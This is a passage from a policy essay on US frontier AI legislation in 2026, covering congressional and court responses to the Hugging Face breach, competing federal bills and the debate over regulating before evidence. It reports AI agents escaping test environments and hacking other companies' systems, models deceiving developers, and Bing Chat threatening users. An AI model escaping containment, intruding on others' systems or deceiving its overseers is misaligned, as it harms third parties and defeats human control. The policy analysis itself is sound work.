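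The Senate took longer to respond. Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September, about seven weeks after the disclosure. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, suggests that a resignation two days earlier also prompted the senators to act. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced that he was leaving because he thought AI companies cared more about beating one another than about safety. That week Bernie Sanders also announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

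A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, under the state's existing law on unauthorised access to computers. Liu reports that the group wants an order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not seeking damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The case could produce a binding limit before any new statute does, though only for OpenAI.

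Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Hawley wanted AI companies to follow the ordinary rule that you pay for what you break. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged strict liability for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove the company was careless. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public, which would mean lawmakers were reacting to an unknown fraction of the warnings. Several senators thought tighter rules might give China the lead, but Ruben Gallego doubted that Beijing would tolerate rogue agents in its own tightly controlled society.

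In Europe, the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic had not led to a penalty by late November.

### What Congress had drafted before the breach

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had written most of it before the breach, although its date makes it look like a direct response. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Roll Call described at the time as "long-expected". The FRONTIER Act is the part about frontier models, rewritten after seven weeks of comments. The file name of the official summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) is dated 21 July, and the bill's several kinds of developer, licensing scheme for auditors and new office in the Commerce Department would have taken more than a couple of days to draft.

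The sponsors' statements also suggest this. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, contains all six. Only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned that week's escape. Scott Peters instead credited researchers' and civil society groups' comments on the earlier draft.

The bill became stricter between June and July. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the July bill would give them 72 hours. The draft's definition of such an incident already required no actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The July bill added deception. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.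 However, the July bill narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The draft's definition could cover damage that builds up over many events, but the July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts only deaths, injuries or losses "arising from a single incident", as the California and New York laws do.

Some of the tightening may have come in the last days before introduction, when the sponsors knew about the breach, but this is unclear from the published record.

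Other proposals were also pending. On 25 June, a month before the breach became known, a House member had introduced a bill to make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Specialists had therefore described the danger and remedies had been proposed, as is usually the case before Congress passes a law in response to a disaster.

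The FRONTIER Act lacked the votes to pass. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and it was still there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies "can self-police". In the Senate, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no solution that would get a vote in the time available.

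### Preemption and the midterm elections

People who wanted a federal rule disagreed mainly about whether it should override state laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, including the frontier AI laws of California and New York, letting companies follow one national rule. Critics feared that Congress would replace working state laws with weaker ones. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption for that reason.

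In July, Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the proposed preemption of state AI laws to the catastrophic-risk subjects their bill covered, leaving states free to act on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In September, Roll Call was still describing the wider three-year version, which fits the June draft better than the July bill. Even the narrow version would have displaced the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

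Anthropic was also circulating its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder. Hashim advocates strong regulation, but his criticism helps qualify Senator Adam Schiff's remark a month earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", since a company can want regulation and still prefer a mild law.

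Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which they called "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By December, none of the three leading federal proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

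AI seems to have decided few votes in that election. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks it mattered mainly in certain local races and ballot measures, although he expects the result to make strong AI legislation more likely. By contrast, Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails. But she has a bill to promote, and a party can win 250 seats for reasons that have little to do with any one of its policies.

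A new majority is also not enough to enact an AI law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the law would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. On those figures, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

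### Three federal proposals

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
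| Republican backing | None formally | None | Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required | Must meet government standards; Commerce can block release |
| Most distinctive part | Lightest of the three | Licensing of advanced models | Liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on the pace of progress |

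Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system, a form of approval regulation that the EU, California and New York avoided. If Congress passed it before any catastrophe, that would be strong evidence against the prediction that early AI rules will require only disclosure.

The SAFE AI Act is stricter still in some ways, although it existed only as a discussion draft. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it, even internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models grow in capability and require the company to keep people meaningfully involved in the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect 18 months after passage. A company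 releasing models at OpenAI's early 2026 rate would release about 14 in that time.

Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, had not joined the revised one, though Trahan said they were still talking. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs in a Congress with new members and new committee chairs.

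### Comparing the episodes

Congress acted more readily on visible harm to individuals than on warnings of catastrophe. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed almost unanimously, while no frontier AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. The Associated Press wrote that even narrow attempts to regulate technology had fallen apart in Congress over the years, but this one succeeded.

In California, however, a bill prompted by deaths became law no faster than one with no victims behind it. Legislators introduced SB 243, which followed the deaths, and SB 53, which did not respond to any, in the same month of 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September and SB 243 two weeks later. SB 53 arguably had a head start, since its sponsor had been working on the subject since early 2024 and had already lost one bill to a veto. Counted from that first bill, it took about 20 months. But the Setzer lawsuit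 was nearly a year old when SB 243 became law, so lawmakers responded to the deaths far more slowly than the 33 days it took in 1852.

The cost of complying with a rule may explain whether it passed better than the kind of harm it addressed. Rules requiring platforms to take down fake nudes and frontier developers to publish safety frameworks both passed, and complying with either costs companies little. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which had the support of grieving parents but would have lost companies many of their young users. The original RAISE Act would have let New York prohibit dangerous releases, but it was narrowed before it took effect. Five or six bills are too few to prove anything, but the cost to companies fits these outcomes better than whether anyone had been hurt.

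Warning incidents seem to have changed what politicians were willing to propose. In June the leading federal draft was mostly about disclosure and would have suspended state laws. Six months later a senator was proposing licences for frontier models, and a Republican was sponsoring a proposal to put government inspectors inside AI companies. Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act partly by citing models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer also cited recent incidents. Their statements are better evidence of the breach's influence than anything in the July bill.

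Bills are easy to propose, though. Kahn found that after famous disasters, committed legislators wrote bolder environmental bills while the average member voted much as before, and lawmakers' response in autumn 2026 could be an early stage of the same pattern. The Hugging Face breach also caused nothing comparable to the injuries thalidomide caused in babies. In that respect it is closer to Three Mile Island, whose intangible effects gave reformers little to use in arguing for change.

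It is too early to call the warning a failure. Congress passed the 1938 drug law about eight months after the elixir deaths and the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, so four or five months without a statute is not unusual. The quickest official responses in 2026 were executive orders and a voluntary accord, which needed no vote, like the break-up of the offshore drilling regulator after Deepwater Horizon.

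If the next Congress passes a frontier law, historians will struggle to say what caused it. Possible causes include the breach, a change of majority that happened mostly for other reasons, drafts already circulating in June, and steady warnings from inside the industry. The cause of the Senate inquiry is similarly unclear. Its stated subject was the breach, but it began two days after the researcher resigned and seven weeks after the breach became public, a period that included the Senate's summer recess.

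## The dispute over acting early or waiting for evidence

By early December 2026, more than four months after the Hugging Face breach, Congress had not passed a frontier AI law. People who want rules before harm see this as the old pattern repeating. Others think lawmakers are right not to legislate against a danger until they understand it.

### Ball's three conditions

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later drafted much of the White House's AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he called the bill premature. It covered no model then available to the public, and he thought a law based on speculation would set a bad precedent for other new technologies. He argued that if a real danger appeared, lawmakers could write a better-targeted law, and that Congress would probably do so instead of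 California.

Ball argued that waiting would prove disastrous only if three things were all true:

1. Models jump from doing little harm to doing catastrophic harm, such as $500 million of damage.
2. Nobody controls those models, because a developer publishes the weights or guards them badly, or because a hostile group builds its own.
3. Governments stay indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

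He found the first condition the most believable. He doubted the second because companies that sell access to a model can watch for misuse. He also did not expect a company with investors to publish a model it knew to be dangerous. He rejected the third because the US government took control of much of daily life within weeks during the pandemic.

The three conditions depend on one another, so multiplying their separate chances can give the wrong answer. With invented chances of 50%, 40% and 30%, the result is 6%. But a government has less time to respond after a sudden jump, and fewer options once weights are published. If its chance of failing in those circumstances is 80%, the combined chance is 16%. Ball also made the third condition too strict, since an alarmed government can still act too late. The pandemic measures were quick by government standards, but the virus was already spreading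 when they came.

Anthropic's Mythos model tested the argument in April 2026. Ball was right that the government would react, but it did so without a law. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and no threshold for deciding when to try. Anthropic could in theory have ignored its request. Ball had expected evidence to produce a better statute, but it first produced what he called "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". When President Trump signed an order on federal reviews of new models, Ball was "fairly confident this is a mistake", according to Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

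Ball's position had moved in the meantime. New "reasoning" models impressed him, and in 2025 he supported SB 53, California's milder second attempt. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, though he thought a model turning against humanity was unlikely. He worries that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that a first rule shapes all the later ones. Open-source AI, for example, might prove good protection against a few companies holding too much power, and a law aimed at rogue models could stifle it.

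Collingridge's power problem, that a technology is hard to change once people depend on it, also applies to law, because people come to depend on rules too. This is a fair objection to acting early, but waiting also creates path dependency, because the industry becomes entrenched in the meantime.

Another objection to early rules is that they use up political support. Reformers may get only one chance, and if they use it on the wrong target, legislators will be tired of the subject when the real danger arrives. California's record counts against this, because its legislature passed SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047. Colorado's record gives the objection more support, because the state replaced its AI Act before it applied. The United States and Britain have both written rules for technology that did not exist yet, with the American reactor licences of 1954 and Britain's 14-day limit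 on embryo research. But "a dangerous model" is much harder to define in advance than a reactor or a 14-day limit.

### Leaving it to the courts

Some opponents of AI statutes would oppose them even after the evidence arrives. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law already covers most of what people fear from AI. Injured people can sue, customers can enforce contracts, and prosecutors can charge fraudsters, whatever tools they used. Judges extend legal principles case by case. He thinks new technologies have repeatedly provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that legal change should be "rare, modest, and general".

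Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that legislators cannot gather the scattered, changing information they would need to predict a technology. He also expects large technology companies to shape the rules, because each has far more at stake than any single voter. Procedure then makes an agency's rules so hard to revise that they go out of date, which lawyers call ossification.

Dickinson draws his history from technologies such as the printing press, magazines and elevators, where the fear mostly exceeded the danger. Steamboat boilers would have fit his argument less well, since salaried inspectors seem to have reduced deaths after lawsuits and prosecutions had failed to. A history of panics has the same defect as a history of disasters, because the historian's choice of cases determines much of the conclusion.

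General law is also weakest against the largest harms, and even Ball, a critic of regulation, accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours "I look forward to suing them" as a sarcastic reply to the argument that the terrorist would be liable for an AI-assisted pandemic.

Applying an old law can still be quicker than passing a new one, as the suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach may show. But that suit rests on a computer-access law, which legislators wrote for a particular technology. Dickinson uses the federal equivalent as a case study in the dangers of technology-specific laws.

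### Preparing society instead of controlling models

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI seriously as a transformative technology but think human institutions will set the pace of its effects. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that still work when a dangerous model is in the wrong hands. They call resilience the "most neglected" of these defences, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for instance by repairing software before attackers find the flaws.

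Resilience is especially useful early in a technology's development because it doesn't require anyone to forecast where an attack will come from. A hospital with good backups is safer whether the attack comes from a frontier model, a small model or a human hacker. Resilience also remains useful after a developer has published a model's weights, when most rules on developers no longer have much effect.

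Resilience costs money, however, and the people who should pay for it often won't. A hospital short of money will not replace its computers to guard against a model it has never heard of, so a government may have to require or fund the work. Defenders also need to learn about a new ability before attackers do. Anthropic gave them that chance with Mythos, but a less careful company might say nothing, which is a reason to want disclosure laws as well as resilience. And no society could simply absorb some harms, such as an engineered pandemic.

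### How a demand for evidence can block evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the best reply to people who want to wait. It responds to, among others, Newsom's veto message and a 2024 article by Bommasani, Narayanan and fifteen others, who wanted a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted policies that were hard to reverse.

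AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI risks and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problems but never issued a public report on their causes. Some evidence is never written down, because lawyers commonly advise companies to keep their engineers' worries out of emails that an opponent could use in court. A legislature that waits for proof of danger before requiring documents may therefore wait indefinitely, because the proof would be in those documents.

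The argument depends on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner. If a threshold of computing power covers a company it shouldn't, a substantive rule might keep a useful product off the market, whereas a registration rule would require some paperwork.

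They list 15 such measures, including registering models, assessing risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety. California and New York have since added several.

Casper and colleagues reply that the paperwork would lead to heavier rules later only if the information persuaded policymakers. That is a little too optimistic, because officials can misread evidence and lobbyists can mislead them. Process rules are not always cheap, either. Much of the EU's regime for high-risk uses consists of documentation and risk management, and over 40 large companies wanted it paused.

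Their distinction also divides SB 1047. The safety plans were process rules, but the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases were substantive, so Ball's objection to those two parts was at least legitimate by their standard. Once he had come round to SB 53, both sides could accept disclosure, which put them closer than their rhetoric suggests. They still disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it can stop a company from doing something.

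### Whether a warning would come in time

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the head of one AI company told him privately that the best case would be a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate (NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). This is second-hand, and Russell did not name the executive, so it is evidence of little more than what one well-placed person expected. Laws in Europe, California and New York already contradict the implied view that governments won't regulate without a disaster if "regulate" means imposing any binding rule, but not if it means having the power to stop releases.

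The executive may also have overestimated how reliably disasters lead to regulation. Kahn's comparison of the 1975 and 1987 votes showed that members of the US House became less willing to make the nuclear industry pay for accidents after the real Chernobyl disaster.

People who would wait for evidence before regulating AI are counting on a smaller warning before any disaster. People who would begin with disclosure are also counting on one, though less obviously, because a report cannot reveal a danger that leaves no trace until the disaster happens. For either approach to prevent a disaster, the warning has to come early enough and people have to read it correctly.

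There are good reasons to expect warnings. On 24 August 2026, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, held an event on failures to contain AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures of this kind in the preceding weeks, according to LawAI (2026).

Whether rules could arrive in time is more doubtful. Dave Kasten, whom Hashim quotes, pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. Ball's own window of 6 to 18 months is also tight, judging by how long existing laws took to go from proposal to enforcement. With 18 months' warning, a law as fast as California's SB 53 would arrive six months early, but one as fast as New York's RAISE Act would be four months late. With six months' warning, both would be late. Executive orders are faster, but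 the one that followed Mythos set up only voluntary reviews.

Understanding what an incident shows is the hardest part. Casper and colleagues give the example of the Challenger space shuttle, which had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. The successes made it easier to neglect the safety warnings. People can similarly misread AI incidents in which nobody dies. One person sees the Hugging Face breach as proof that agents can escape, while another concludes that the safeguards are good enough because engineers caught the agents. British officials did not change the lifeboat table even after the wreck of the Norge, which was a much clearer warning.

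Some people are trying to make warnings less dependent on accidents. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, which could be an early sign of AI speeding up its own development. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which is necessary because a reassuring result goes out of date within months. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the US government make insurers price severe AI risks, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks. A price would give legislators a concrete loss to debate, although insurers would have almost no record from which to judge how likely the loss was.

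### Disclosure first, strict rules later

Several designs are meant to avoid the choice between acting early and waiting. California and New York already use the simplest, which is to require information now and decide on limits later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said his company backed such laws because the evidence from disclosure could help lawmakers write rules aimed precisely at the worst risks once the risks became clearer.

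In June 2026 he said that this moment had come. He wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that AI needed binding regulation like that for cars, aircraft and drugs. He had Mythos in mind and expected biological dangers and "serious AI autonomy risks" to follow, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He is hardly neutral, since a large company can often bear the cost of regulation better than its smaller rivals. His own company's model seems to have persuaded him, and he did not need a disclosure law to learn about it.

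Disclosure eases the information problem, but the power problem gets worse because the industry grows while officials collect reports. When they are ready to act, they face a stronger opponent than they would have at the start. The second stage needs a new statute, and Congress had not passed one six months after Amodei's announcement.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), propose that governments avoid over-regulating for now but build the institutions they would need to regulate far more powerful systems, an approach they call "radical optionality" (Bullock 2026). LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) presents this as a way out of the apparent conflict between innovation and safety. Governments could respond to a warning sooner because the experts would already be in their jobs, but the EU's thinly staffed AI Office shows how hard it is to staff such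 institutions. Expertise also doesn't give officials the legal power to stop anything, and legislators would still have to vote to grant it.

### Triggers and expiry dates

A legislature could instead pass the strict rule early but have it take effect only when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. For example, if a test showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company would have to restrict access to the model. This eases both halves of the dilemma because the rule burdens only companies whose models have shown a dangerous ability, and lawmakers commit to it before they know which company will object first.

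*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) examines a proposal to make developers evaluate their internal models before using them to build the next ones. Lorica is wary of new regulation and considers the risk of catastrophe low, but finds this idea more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, which nobody has defined clearly. Lorica still asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer largely does both.

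Even an honestly run test makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches eight of them but also flags one in ten of the safe models. It will flag 17 models, nine of them safe, and pass two dangerous ones. The companies with the nine safe models will have a legitimate complaint and will press for a looser threshold. These numbers are invented too, but any trigger for a rare danger has the same problem unless the test is extremely accurate.

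An expiry date ends a law after a set period unless legislators renew it. This addresses Dickinson's worry about ossification and makes a bad rule easier to undo. But it worsens the power problem, because opponents can end the law by preventing a renewal vote instead of having to win a vote to repeal it, and by then they may be much richer.

Two American laws show how much the fate of a temporary law depends on who wants it renewed. Congress created a temporary terrorism insurance programme in 2002 and extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, as insurers and property owners had asked. The 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it lapse in 2004. A temporary frontier AI law would probably be more like the weapons ban, because it would benefit the whole public but impose costs on a few companies. A safer law would require a regulator to review the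 evidence by a fixed date but would stay in force until somebody changed it.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball would rather regulate the developer than use a computing threshold. In 2025 he and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, suggested choosing which companies to regulate by features such as their spending on AI research. Lawmakers would then not need to know which model will be dangerous or how much computing power it will take. The duties could also cover security, internal use and the treatment of whistleblowers, none of which is specific to one model. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its revenue threshold.

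This eases the information problem for as long as the dangerous work stays inside a few big companies. It fails when a small company finds a cheaper method or a big one publishes its model weights. It does little about the power problem, because the companies it singles out are the ones best able to fight back.

### Approval before release

Approval regulation is the most demanding of these designs and the only one that reverses the burden of proof. A company must produce the evidence before it can sell its product, so when evidence is lacking, the company has to wait rather than the regulator. Approval can also stop dangers that nobody foresaw, as when the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market. In theory, it therefore helps with both halves of the dilemma.

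Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and Carson Ezell examined in 2024 whether the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI. They defined approval regulation as a licence that depends on required experiments, and found that a direct copy would fit badly. A drug is a fixed substance, but developers keep updating AI models and others build on them, so it is unclear what the "product" is. Drug experts broadly know what sorts of injury to look for, whereas the possible harms from AI are so uncertain that nobody can sensibly estimate their probability. A bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, but an AI model can also harm people who never used it. Responsibility is also divided among those who train, adapt and deploy the model.

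The other objection is delay. In a June 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argued that AI companies earn back the cost of a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of waiting shortens that window. If the window is four months, a 30-day review uses up about a quarter of it. Around that time, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), so he now has an interest in the answer. The loss is that large only if rivals do not have to wait. If every leading developer faces the same review, the window mostly moves later instead of shrinking, although competitors in countries without a review could still shorten it.

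Carpenter and Ezell suggested that regulators could overcome some of these difficulties by learning from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better tests. Regulators would then require disclosure first and approval last. This is a sensible way to learn, but each step gives companies more time to become too important for regulators to refuse them approval.
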